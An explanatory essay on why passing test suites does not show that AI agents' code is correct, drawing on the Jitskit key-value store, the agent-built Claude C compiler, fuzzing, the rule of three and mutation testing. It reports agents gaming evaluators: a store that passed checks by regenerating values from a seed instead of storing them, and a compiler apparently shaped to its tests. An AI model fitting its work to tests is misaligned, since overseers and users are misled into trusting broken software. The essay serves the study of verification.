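# When passing every test does not show that an AI agent's work is correct

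## What tests check, and what "correct" means

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares what the program does with what it should do. Programmers have long relied on tests, but they usually had other reasons to trust the code, because they had written it themselves or a colleague had read it. Those reasons are often missing when the code comes from an AI agent, which is an AI model that repeatedly writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises, with little or no human input. An agent can produce a whole program that nobody reads, and then the only evidence that the program is correct is often that it passed a set of tests (a test suite).

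*One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts an example that Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave at the AI Conference. An agent made a key-value store about six times faster. A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a name, called a key, and uses that key to retrieve it later. The faster version passed its tests, but it had stopped storing the values.

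*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel et al., 2026) describes Jitskit, a pipeline in which agents write a key-value store from scratch for one particular workload, measure its speed and revise it. In one run, after about twelve rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold. The workload came from YCSB, a standard database benchmark that uses a formula to generate each test value from the key and a small seed. The agent's new store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and ran the formula again at every read. This returned the same bytes that had been written, so the correctness checks passed.

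The store was faster because it needed less memory. In the YCSB-style workloads that the team used for its main comparisons, it had to hold 250 million values of 100 bytes each, about 25 gigabytes, in some runs with only 8 gigabytes of memory. Storing 16 bytes per key would reduce that to 4 gigabytes, which fits in memory, so the store would never have to read from disk. A human reviewer, surprised by the speedup, read the code and found a random-number generator where it should have been looking up values. In another of the team's runs, the store kept only one bit per key, made up each value on request, and ran 37 times faster.

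Each correctness check in this story wrote a value, read it back and compared the two. The *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. Here it was the rule that the bytes returned must equal the bytes last written, but it can also be an expected value, a second program or a person. Barr, Harman and colleagues point out in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a person has to judge whether each observed behaviour is correct. Cem Kaner's *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* names two ways an oracle can mislead a tester: a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed, and a false alarm, where the tester believes that a sound program has failed. The checks on the key-value store produced a miss, although the oracle was right about every read.

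The *specification* is the statement, written or formal, of what the software must do. Work is *plausible* if it passes the available tests and *correct* if it does what the specification and the software's users require. The sixfold faster store was plausible but incorrect. The distinction comes from research on automatic program repair, where software generates fixes for bugs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the fixes reported by three such systems and found that the overwhelming majority were incorrect.

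Whether the agent can see the tests also matters. The agent can run *visible tests* while it works, but it never sees *held-out tests*, which are used only to judge the finished work. A held-out test with unpredictable values would have exposed the store at once. Liu and colleagues recommend a remedy that works in much the same way, which is to mix fresh hidden randomness into the values on every run so that no formula can reproduce them.

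### The agent's loop and the limits of reading

Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a paper that Stoica co-wrote, call the agent's cycle the implementation–verification loop. It starts from a set of requirements, R, and a model, M, of the environment in which the program will run. The agent writes an implementation, P, and submits it to an evaluator, E, which may be a test suite, a code review or a proof checker. If E rejects P, the error messages and scores guide the next version. The loop ends when

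E(P, R, M) = pass.

Only P changes while the loop runs. Each failed test, error trace and benchmark score provides a little more information about what E rewards, so the surviving versions of P increasingly fit E. Fitting E usually means fixing real faults, but in the key-value store it meant finding a formula.

The loop can cheaply produce code faster than anyone can read it. Liu and colleagues say that agents now routinely write, debug and restructure codebases of 10,000 to 100,000 lines, citing among other work a C compiler built by a team of agents. A reviewer who read 400 lines an hour would need 250 hours to read 100,000 lines, which is more than six working weeks. One of Liu and colleagues' own runs went through 50 rounds of revision in under twelve hours and cost $79, so a reader who started on an early version would soon be reading a superseded one. The problem is worse in large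 organisations, whose codebases can run to tens of millions of lines. Jarmak (2026) observes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that neither the agent nor the reviewer inspects the whole system in such codebases.

Even if there were time to read the code, reading could miss faults. In one Jitskit run, a read operation could return a value that another part of the program was halfway through overwriting. Ten code audits missed this fault, but the automated correctness check found it in three out of 675 million reads. In the same project, a person reading the code also caught a problem that the tests had passed.

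### The requirement gap and the model gap

The test compared bytes correctly over a huge number of reads, but it did not reveal that nothing was in storage, because a formula supplied the right answer each time. More reads of the same kind would have passed too. Krentsel and colleagues locate the problem outside the loop, in two of the things it relies on without checking.

The *requirement gap* is the difference between the behaviour a program's users and owners want and the written requirements. The Berkeley researchers admit that they did not think to write that the store must preserve whatever values its clients supply, and few people would. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and the conditions in real use. ("Model" here means a description of the environment, not an AI model.) The benchmark's values followed a formula, unlike a customer's photographs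 or account records.

Closing only one gap would have left the other open. Random values in the benchmark would have defeated this shortcut, but the requirement would still have been missing, and another shortcut might have passed the tests. If the requirement had been written down with the values still predictable, the rule would have been sound, but the tests could not have enforced it.

It is debatable whether this case involves a missing requirement. The sample requirement card that Liu and colleagues print already includes the rule that a read returns the last value written. If that rule covers every value a client might ever send, it forbids the shortcut, and only the test data is at fault. Distinguishing missing requirements from unrealistic test environments is still useful because they need different repairs. Only someone with the authority to say what the software is for can supply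 a missing requirement, whereas fixing an unrealistic test environment requires evidence about the real one.

Two other episodes from the same project each show one gap on its own. In the first, the specification gave the store a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The agent's first workable version used all 8 while idle and crashed within 30 seconds of the start of the evaluation. The specification didn't mention leaving room for working memory because its author had assumed that any reasonable design would do so. This requirement gap was harmless because the test failed and the team added a line about headroom. In the second, the agent dropped the hash function, which scatters arbitrary keys evenly across a table, and used each key directly as a position in the table. This worked because the keys in the test data happened to be closely packed whole numbers. With text keys or widely spaced numbers,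 entries would have collided and the store would have returned wrong answers without any warning. This was a model gap, and the shortcut passed the tests until an auditing agent reran them with scrambled keys.

Both gaps predate AI. Krentsel and colleagues trace them through decades of software engineering and through the economics of contracts, where no document can provide for every contingency. They argue that agents make the gaps more dangerous because an agent can try far more versions against the same evaluator than a person could, and because it often lacks the background knowledge that an experienced developer uses to fill in what a specification leaves out. For example, a human expert would probably have rejected a store that doesn't save any data, whatever its score.

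### Why no number of tests is enough

Even if the written requirements were complete and the test environment faithful, a test suite would try only some of the cases that the requirements cover, and a program could break a requirement in an untested case. Krentsel and colleagues call this the evaluation gap. Unlike the other two gaps, it lies inside the loop, and a formal proof can in principle close it.

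The classic account of why passing tests doesn't show that a system is correct is *Notes on Structured Programming* by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970). He considered a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 possible pairs, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds per multiplication, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform almost none of these multiplications in its working life, but its users need every one to be right because they can't know in advance which ones they will ask for. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, which can miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...".

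Faster hardware has not made it practical to test every input. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^64 × 2^64 = 2^128 possible inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38. A billion machines, each running a billion tests a second, would need more than ten trillion years to try them all. A key-value store has even more cases to test, because the correct result of a read depends on the whole history of writes and deletions before it.

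Hillel Wayne notes an exception to the dictum in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has a small, finite set of inputs, testing all of them proves it correct. An 8-bit adder, for example, has only 65,536 input pairs. Krentsel and colleagues use the same adder as a case in which the requirement and model gaps close too, because the formula (x + y) mod 256 expresses the whole requirement and the input pairs cover every case the adder can face. Even then, the tests prove only that the sums are correct, and properties such as speed and heat tolerance must be checked separately.

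Larger programs are also less likely to be correct. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of N components has probability p of being correct, the whole program has a probability of about p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, would be correct about 37 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that faults in different components are independent, which they seldom are, but it is clear enough that adding components lowers the probability. Dijkstra's answer was to stop treating the program as a black box and to structure it so that a person could follow why it works, but an agent-built program is still a black box if nobody reads it.

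### The argument from passed tests to correct work

Anyone who accepts a program because its tests passed is relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument of this form:

1. The tests pass.
2. The tests represent the requirement.
3. The work was not shaped to the tests.
4. So the work is correct.

Examinations rely on the same reasoning. A good mark is evidence that a student knows the subject if the marking is accurate, the questions are a fair sample of the syllabus, and the student had not seen the paper beforehand. In both cases, the conclusion is at best probable. Dijkstra's point still applies when all three conditions hold, because a fair sample can miss a rare fault. Jarmak therefore treats a passing change to a program as a hypothesis about correctness. Further tests can refute the hypothesis, but passing them shows only that no test run so far has found a fault.

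The first premise has proved false on a large scale, even though it seems too obvious to state. Qi and colleagues checked the published fixes of the three repair systems and found that most did not produce the right outputs even on the tests that were supposed to have validated them. Errors in the evaluation software had hidden this. In other failures, the work does pass the tests, but a later step in the argument is wrong.

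| What goes wrong | Premise it breaks |
|---|---|
| The test machinery misreports results, or ran on a different version of the program | The tests pass |
| The tests try too few cases, or run code without checking what it produces | The tests represent the requirement |
| Nobody wrote the requirement down | The tests represent the requirement |
| Test conditions differ from real ones | The tests represent the requirement |
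| The existing program that supplies the "right" answers is itself wrong | The tests represent the requirement |
| Nobody knows the right answer, as in many data analyses | The tests represent the requirement |
| A machine-checked proof, standing in for tests, proves the wrong statement | The tests represent the requirement |
| The agent fits its work to the visible tests | The work was not shaped to the tests |
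| The agent writes both the program and its tests, and the same misunderstanding enters both | The second and the third |

The damage in the key-value store came from breaking the second and third premises together. The same study ran YCSB-style workloads on RocksDB and Redis, two widely used stores written by people. Predictable values did no harm there because those programs store whatever they receive, so checking only the returned bytes is a fair test of them. The same test became worthless once an agent had spent a dozen rounds searching for anything that would raise the score. How well a test suite represents a requirement therefore depends partly on how hard the programmer or agent has searched for ways to pass it, and a suite that worked well for human programmers for years may give much weaker evidence about an agent's work.

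## How much evidence a passed test suite gives

How much weaker the evidence becomes depends on figures that are usually unknown, especially how often a wrong program would pass the same tests. Some of these figures are known for a C compiler that AI agents wrote in early 2026, because outsiders later tested it much harder than its makers had. A compiler translates code written in a language such as C into instructions that a processor runs.

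Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. He had 16 copies of the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model write the compiler from scratch in the programming language Rust, without internet access. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file, did the work, merged it into the shared code and released the claim. A script then started a new session, and the cycle repeated. No person or coordinating agent assigned the tasks. In two weeks the agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, which cost just under $20,000.

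Because nobody was steering the agents, the tests had to guide them. Carlini writes that the verifier must be "nearly perfect", or the agents will solve the wrong problem, and he spent most of his effort on the tests and their feedback. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests whenever he noticed a new kind of mistake. At first, each agent picked a failing test and worked on it. Once 99 per cent of the tests passed, the agents moved on to compiling real programs and finally the Linux kernel. At that stage, Carlini used GCC, the standard free C compiler, to narrow down which files the new compiler was compiling incorrectly.

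The finished compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three families of processor. It also compiles the databases SQLite, Redis and PostgreSQL, and a working copy of the video game Doom. It passes 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture test".

Carlini also lists the compiler's limitations. It needs GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors, because its own version came to more than 60 kilobytes, over Linux's 32-kilobyte limit. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a runnable file, were still buggy. Some projects don't build, the compiled programs run slowly, and the Rust code falls well short of an expert's. Late in the project, new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked. Carlini warns that when tests pass, people are tempted to think an autonomous project is finished,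 though it seldom is. His list doesn't mention the fault that compiler users fear most, which is silently translating a valid program into one that does something else.

### What the fuzzers found

Programmers call this fault a *miscompilation*. It turns up later as an inexplicable bug in somebody else's program, whereas a crash is obvious at once.

Ordinary tests gave little hint of the problem. In February 2026 the blogger shbhmrzd compiled a series of small programs with both Claude's C compiler and GCC and compared what they printed (*Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC*). The programs covered memory layout, recursion, macros, function pointers, code split across several files, and unusual cases in decimal arithmetic, such as infinities and negative zero. The results all matched, down to the last decimal place. Another test confirmed that Claude's compiler worked out 24 × 60 ×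 60, the number of seconds in a day, in advance and put 86,400 straight into the compiled program. Yet the same kind of advance calculation went wrong for expressions like −8u. The "u" marks the 8 as unsigned, so it can't be negative, and in 32 bits the answer has to wrap round to 4,294,967,288. Someone testing constant arithmetic by hand probably won't think of negating an unsigned number.

A *fuzzer* generates large numbers of random inputs, so it doesn't depend on anyone thinking of the right case. Csmith and YARPGen, two fuzzers from John Regehr's research group at the University of Utah, generate random C programs. The tester also needs an oracle to decide whether each program was compiled correctly. YARPGen in effect contains an interpreter, so it can predict the number that each program should print. Csmith can't predict this, so its users compile each program with two compilers, or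 with one compiler in two modes, and compare the results, which is called *differential testing*.

Regehr (2026) cites fuzzing results from the Claude compiler's public issue tracker, in which the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. With samples this small, the true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 22 per cent for Csmith and from 2 to 11 per cent for YARPGen. These are rates per program. The share of individual operations that go wrong must be much lower, because a generated program can be long, but real programs are long too.

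Regehr then ran YARPGen against the compiler himself. A long random program that fails is nearly useless for finding the cause, so he passed each one to C-Vise, a tool that keeps cutting pieces out of a program for as long as the failure persists. Typically only a few lines remain. One of the programs he ended up with works like this:

1. An unsigned 32-bit variable, `a`, holds 3,357,492,005.
2. The statement `b = a / (long)3` divides it by three using 64-bit arithmetic and stores the result in `b`, a signed 32-bit variable.
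3. The program combines `b` with a running value that starts at zero, and prints the result.

The right answer is 1,119,164,001, since whole-number division drops the fraction. The value of `a`, 3,357,492,005, is too large for a signed 32-bit variable, which can hold at most 2,147,483,647. Read as a signed number, the same bits represent −937,475,291. A compiler that mistakenly treated `a` as signed would use that negative number in the division, and the program would print 18,446,744,073,397,059,853.

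Regehr doesn't say which compiler fault this program exposed, but one of those he lists closely matches it. The compiler divided by constants using a fast method that is valid only for values in the signed 32-bit range, but it also applied the method to unsigned values above that range. Such a fault would not affect the result if `a` held 42, because it requires an unsigned variable, a value in the upper half of its range, a wider type and a division by a constant, all in one expression. A random generator produces such combinations quickly, but a person would have to suspect the fault before writing a test for it.

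### Eleven repairs and a count of 34

Regehr gave each shortened program to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked it to fix the bug and add a test for it. After 11 repairs, YARPGen ran overnight through about 200,000 programs without finding a miscompilation. He then switched to Csmith, which also found none in another night of about 200,000 programs.

The Csmith result is more informative than the YARPGen result. YARPGen's failures had guided the repairs, so when it stopped finding failures, that might have meant only that Codex had fitted the compiler to YARPGen. Regehr had not used Csmith's failures to guide any repairs, so Csmith served as a held-out test. The failure rate on its programs fell from around 14 per cent to a level too low to detect in a night of testing. The test was imperfect because the same group wrote both fuzzers, which may miss the same bugs.

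Regehr hasn't read the repairs. He says he doesn't care to study the code and doesn't know whether the repairs are good in any sense beyond seeming to work. Codex went badly wrong once, when C-Vise had cut a program down to one whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. The standard allows any output from such a program, so there was nothing to fix, and Regehr threw away Codex's work.

Three and a half weeks later, Regehr (2026) gave a different number in *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*. He writes that the compiler still had "34 nasty miscompilation bugs" after passing the torture suite, and that it wouldn't have had them if the agents had used Csmith and YARPGen while building it. He doesn't list the 34 or explain the rise from 11. The figures may count different things, since the 11 are repairs, each with its own published code change, and one repair can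 fix several bugs. Further fuzzing may also have found more bugs. If so, both of the overnight runs that found nothing had missed them, and they must have been either rare or outside the range of programs that those runs generated. The 11 is the documented number of repairs the compiler needed before the fuzzers stopped finding bugs, and the 34 is best read as a later total without a breakdown. On either count, the original tests had missed many bugs.

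A separate dispute concerns why they missed it. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, reviewed the code two weeks before Regehr published his results. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called it a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team, but thought that several design choices suggested it was built to pass tests. He described the code generator as a "toy" and criticised the optimiser for re-reading its own assembly text instead of working on a structured internal form. He also found that the parser handled errors badly and got some unusual cases wrong. Most seriously, the compiler appeared not to read the system's header files, which describe the standard library, and had the parts that its tests needed hard-coded. He concluded that it wouldn't generalise well beyond its test suite.

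Regehr's experiment bears on that prediction. Eleven repairs were enough for the part of C that the fuzzers cover, so in that part the compiler's design was sound and its mistakes were shallow. He notes that the compiler could easily have turned out to be "irrevocably specialized" for its original tests, with a design that no patching could make general. He says most of the mistakes were what one would expect from someone who had not read the C standard carefully, and he can't recall ever finding one like them in GCC.

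But Lattner's main complaint concerned headers, and the short program above declares the one library function it uses instead of including a header, so programs like it can't confirm or refute his complaint. Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, by another experienced compiler writer, reports that the compiler handled rare features of the language well but accepted many programs that the C standard requires it to reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on whole data structures. Csmith and YARPGen can't expose this weakness because they are built to produce valid programs. The core of the compiler was evidently more general than Lattner expected, but his complaint about headers still stands.

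### The rule of three

A clean night sounds like strong evidence, and a short calculation gives its strength. Suppose the compiler mistranslates each random program with probability p. The chance that it gets one program right is 1 − p, and the chance that it gets n independent programs right is

(1 − p)^n.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the same expression when they work out how long critical software needs testing. To find the largest p that a clean run leaves reasonably open, set the expression equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

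n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

If n random tests all pass, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. This means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, a run without failures would happen less than one time in twenty. A clean run of 101 programs would only have put the rate below 3 per cent. For 200,000 programs the bound is 0.0015 per cent, or one program in about 67,000. An organisation that compiled a thousand such programs a day could still get five wrongly compiled programs a year without contradicting Regehr's result.

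The rule applies only to a program that doesn't change during the run, so each repair sets n back to zero. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that a repair can introduce a new fault of any size, and that testing can rule this out only by running the software for a long time afterwards. This matters for projects like Carlini's, where repairs often broke working code. Regehr's two nights both count toward n because they came after his last repair.

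He also stopped at the first version that got through a night without a failure, so there were several chances for a faulty version to pass by luck. If twelve successive versions each had a failure rate exactly at the bound, there would be a 46 per cent chance that at least one would pass. This matters little here, because the early versions' failure rates were far above the bound. A compiler that mistranslated even one program in a thousand would have a probability of about 10^−87 of translating all 200,000 correctly.

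The rule also depends on the oracle. A Csmith run counts a program as correctly compiled when two compilers agree, so it misses any mistake that both make.

### Programs the fuzzer doesn't generate

The biggest limitation is that p is the failure rate on programs that Csmith randomly generates, not on real software. The rule of three gives no bound on the failure rate for kinds of programs that Csmith never generates.

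At one point Csmith had more or less stopped finding bugs in the current versions of GCC and LLVM, but other techniques then found large numbers that remained. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) conclude that a generator stops finding bugs because its biases keep it from testing parts of the compiler, so a lack of new bugs doesn't mean the compiler is free of them. They wrote YARPGen partly for this reason, and it found more than 220 further bugs in GCC, LLVM and Intel's compiler. Their paper *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages* reports that a later version of YARPGen, aimed at loops, found another 122 across several compilers. Regehr used version 1 on the Claude compiler, so his night of testing without finding a bug is weaker evidence about code that depends heavily on loops.

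New program generators keep finding bugs in GCC, even after decades of use. RISE, an open-source software project, runs Csmith and YARPGen against GCC continuously because they find bugs that GCC's own test suite misses. *GapForge* (2026) describes a fuzzer that uses a language model to write programs aimed at parts of a compiler that earlier tests left unexecuted. The fuzzer found eight crashes and four miscompilations in GCC and LLVM. One of the LLVM miscompilations appeared only when a program had a chain of related conditions on the same number, spread over nested branches. In SemiAnalysis' *Finding miscompiles for fun not profit*, an engineer used Codex and Claude to fuzz ptxas, a production compiler for Nvidia's graphics processors. The engineer had expected a handful of bugs after weeks of work, but had 40 miscompiled programs after three days and about 80 a week later, although some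 of them probably share a cause.

One night is also short by the standards of the field. *A clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019) quotes Csmith's creators on their attempt to break CompCert, a C compiler whose developers wrote its optimisations together with machine-checked proofs. They spent about six CPU-years, equivalent to running one processor continuously for six years, and found no case where the version then under development produced wrong code. Every other compiler they had tested produced some. That result supports a much stronger claim about CompCert than two nights without failures supports about the Claude compiler.

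### Why testing can't show very high reliability

For a compiler under trial, one error in 67,000 programs may be tolerable, but safety engineers often need a far lower failure rate. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered flight software that may fail with a probability of at most one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such software would have to run for about ten billion hours, on average, before failing. One test machine would therefore take an average of 1.14 million years to show a failure, and ten thousand machines running in parallel would still take 114 years.

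Testing can still take far too long when engineers fix bugs as they appear and project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. In one of its programs, the failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent after the first bug was fixed to less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. Extending the trend, they estimated that 23 bugs would have to be removed before the software met the flight requirement, and that waiting for the last of these to appear would take about 340,000 years.

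Littlewood and Strigini explain why the waiting gets so long. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find, and repairing them improves the program less. When one command and control system was tested, the estimated time to the next failure rose by a factor of 3.7 between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose by a factor of nearly 12. They also cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running. Regehr's 11 repairs dealt with faults that were relatively easy to find.

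They derive a simple forecast as well. Suppose a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a thousand clean hours, the chance of another thousand clean hours is one half. If we apply the same formula to numbers of tests, 200,000 clean programs give an even chance that the next 200,000 will also be clean, but a 95 per cent chance only that the next 10,500 or so will be.

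An observer who starts with a favourable opinion of the program can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure but is prepared to test for only a thousand. The tester more or less has to believe the claim before the test begins. A simple design, a proof, or a long record with similar products might support such a belief, but a 100,000-line program that nobody has read offers few such grounds. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

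These figures concern systems that run continuously and need testing in roughly real time. A compiler is easier to test, because its tests are short and can run on many machines at once. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate below one in a billion programs would take three billion tests without a failure, or about 41 years of nights like Regehr's. A thousand such machines could do it in 15 nights. Butler and Finelli accept that shorter tests reduce the wait for a failure. They calculate that if a system received only one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 16 days.

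Cheaper computing has made long test campaigns more practical since 1993. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back on their 1993 paper and observe that once a tester can run an enormous number of tests, the main doubt is whether the test machinery and the oracle can be trusted. Few people could honestly put the chance of an undetected fault in their own test setup as low as one in a billion. Beyond some point, further clean runs add almost no evidence that the software is correct, because a broken test setup would explain them just as well.

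### How far a pass should raise confidence

The rule of three suits a tester who runs thousands of random tests. Someone who has received a finished program, or build, from an agent usually has a different kind of evidence, a fixed suite and a single report that everything passed. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows what that report is worth. It takes its simplest form with odds:

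odds after the pass = odds before × (chance that a correct build passes ÷ chance that a wrong build passes).

Suppose a build has a 50 per cent chance of being correct before testing, a correct build always passes, and a wrong build passes 10 per cent of the time. A pass then raises the probability that the build is correct to 91 per cent. If wrong builds passed as often as correct ones, the probability would stay at 50 per cent after a pass.

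| Chance that a wrong build passes | Confidence after a pass, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 92% |
| 10% | 91% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 18% |
| 100% | 50% | 10% |

An agent that revises its work until it passes moves that work towards the bottom row. It tries again whenever a wrong build fails, so with enough attempts nearly every build that reaches the user has passed, whether or not it is correct.

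The starting figure of 50 per cent is high for large programs, since hardly anyone would give even odds that a new 100,000-line compiler contains no faults. Starting from one in a thousand, the same test result raises confidence only to about 1 per cent. It makes more sense to ask whether the compiler's failure rate is below some tolerable level, because that could well be true and tests can support it. Littlewood and Strigini's later paper similarly distinguishes evidence that software is perfect from evidence that it rarely fails.

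The 10 per cent depends on how often the wrong build fails, not only on the test suite. Fifteen random programs have a 90 per cent chance of exposing a compiler that mistranslates 14 per cent of programs. If the compiler mistranslates only one program in 10,000, the same chance of detection takes about 23,000 programs. A competent agent mostly produces builds that are nearly good, and a suite that is excellent at catching bad builds can be almost useless at catching these.

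Assuming that correct builds always pass barely affects the arithmetic. If a faulty or unreliable test made correct builds fail a fifth of the time, a pass would still raise confidence from 50 to 89 per cent. The harm comes when a correct build fails, because an agent told to keep going until everything passes may change correct code to satisfy a wrong test. A developer who is sure of the code may question the test instead.

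Revision often fixes the fault rather than hiding it, so the claim that confidence stays at 50 per cent when an agent revises also needs qualifying. Suppose that in 100 projects the first build is correct in 50 and wrong in 50, and the test suite catches 45 of the wrong ones. If the agents get only one attempt, 55 builds pass and 50 of those are correct, which gives the same 91 per cent as before. Now suppose the agents revise the 45 failures until they pass. If every revision satisfies the tests without fixing the fault, 100 builds pass and 50 are correct. If 30 of the 45 revisions fix the fault, 80 of the 100 are correct. The user sees 100 passes in both cases and can't tell from them which case it is. Confidence therefore depends on the share of revisions that were real repairs, and finding that share requires tests that the agents did not use when revising.

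Carlini's agents revised the Claude compiler until it passed 99 per cent of most of its test suites, but an outside test with Csmith then showed that it still mistranslated about one random program in seven. Codex revised it again until YARPGen found no errors, and Csmith, again as an outside test, found none either. An agent would find it hard to pass a fuzzer by hiding errors instead of fixing them, because the fuzzer tests every new version on new programs. If each wrong version has a small chance q of passing a fresh set of tests, an agent that makes ten attempts has at most about a 10q chance of getting a wrong version through. With a weak suite, where q is 10 per cent, ten attempts make a false pass likely. With 200,000 fresh programs and a compiler that fails on one in a thousand, 10q is only about 10^−86.

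## Code that tests run but do not check

Few teams measure how often incorrect code would pass their tests. They usually measure *coverage*, the share of the code that the tests execute, which a tool can record automatically. Line coverage is the share of executable lines that ran at least once. Branch coverage is the share of possible decision outcomes that occurred during testing, so an "if" whose condition was true in every test counts as half covered.

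Coverage has a sound basis, because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. But running the code is only the start, and Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, rank line coverage among the weaker measures because executing a faulty line doesn't necessarily reveal the fault. For a test to expose a fault, four things have to happen:

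1. The test reaches the faulty code.
2. The fault corrupts the program's state, so that a stored value or a choice of branch is wrong.
3. The corruption carries through to an output.
4. The test checks that output against the right answer.

Coverage measures only how much of the code the tests run. A suite that ran every line without checking any results would have 100 per cent coverage but would catch only crashes.

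### A discount at exactly 100

Suppose a shop takes 10 per cent off every order of 100 or more. A correct program might look like this:

```
def price(total):
    if total >= 100:
        return total * 0.9
    return total
```

Now suppose the programmer writes `>` ("greater than") instead of `>=` ("at least"). The test suite has two tests, which check that an order of 50 costs 50 and an order of 200 costs 180. Both pass, and together they run every line and take both branches, so line and branch coverage are 100 per cent. But a customer who spends exactly 100 is charged 100 instead of 90. For the most critical flight software, aviation rules require a stricter kind of coverage that looks at each condition inside a decision. That coverage would also be complete here, because this decision has only one condition.

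Both tests reach the fault, but neither gets to the second step, because an order of 50 is below the threshold under either rule and an order of 200 is above it. Only an order of exactly 100 makes the program compute a wrong value, and even a test with that order could miss the fault. If the customer also had a voucher that fixed the final bill at 80, the error would not reach the output. If the test asserted only that the price was not negative, the wrong price would pass.

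### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing measures all four steps together. A tool makes many copies of the program, called *mutants*, each with one small deliberate fault, such as a changed constant or a deleted call, and runs the test suite on every mutant. The suite "kills" a mutant if at least one test fails, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed. The table gives the prices that six mutants of the discount program would charge, with wrong prices in bold.

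| Version | Order of 50 | Order of 200 | Order of 100 | Order of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 50 | 180 | 90 | 99 |
| `>=` becomes `>` | 50 | 180 | **100** | 99 |
| `>=` becomes `<` | **45** | **200** | **100** | **89.1** |
| Threshold becomes 101 | 50 | 180 | **100** | 99 |
| Threshold becomes 99 | 50 | 180 | 90 | **89.1** |
| `0.9` becomes `1` | 50 | **200** | **100** | 99 |
| `return total` becomes `return 0` | **0** | 180 | 90 | **0** |

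The two original tests kill three of the six mutants, for a score of 50 per cent. A test at 100 kills two more, and a test at 99 kills the last. The original tests already covered every branch, so a programmer who relied on branch coverage would have stopped after those two.

Some mutants, called *equivalent mutants*, behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. Inozemtseva and Holmes give the example of a loop that counts up from zero in steps of one and stops when the counter equals 10. If a tool changes "equals 10" to "is at least 10", the loop still stops at 10. Equivalent mutants should not count towards the score, but no program can identify all of them, and checking by hand is slow. Researchers therefore often assume that any mutant missed by a project's whole test suite is equivalent. In the five programs that Inozemtseva and Holmes studied, this assumption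 excluded between 0.4 and 35 per cent of the mutants. The assumption is reasonable for comparing parts of a suite with the whole, but a team that used it to judge its full suite would always get a score of 100 per cent.

Planted faults may also differ from real ones. A mutation tool alters existing code, so it can't imitate a programmer who forgot a feature. *LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to carry out long written proposals for large software systems, comes closer by altering the requirements. It changed one section of a proposal at a time and used language models to rewrite the correct solution to match the altered version. Each wrong solution still had to pass the tests of existing behaviour. The tests for the new features caught 61 per cent of 1,688 such solutions. Adding more tests raised that to 96 per cent.

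*Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) compared mutants with 357 real faults in five Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after the team controlled for coverage. Papadakis and colleagues reported in 2018 that this correlation nearly disappears among suites with the same number of tests. Researchers have similarly disagreed about whether suites with higher coverage detect more faults once the number of tests is taken into account.

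### Whether coverage predicts fault detection

Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 31,000 random subsets of the developers' own tests for five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They measured each subset's coverage and its mutation score, the share of deliberately introduced faults that the tests detect. Subsets with higher coverage detected more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. Among subsets of equal size, the correlation between coverage and mutation score was low to moderate, and stricter kinds of coverage predicted the score no better than line coverage did.

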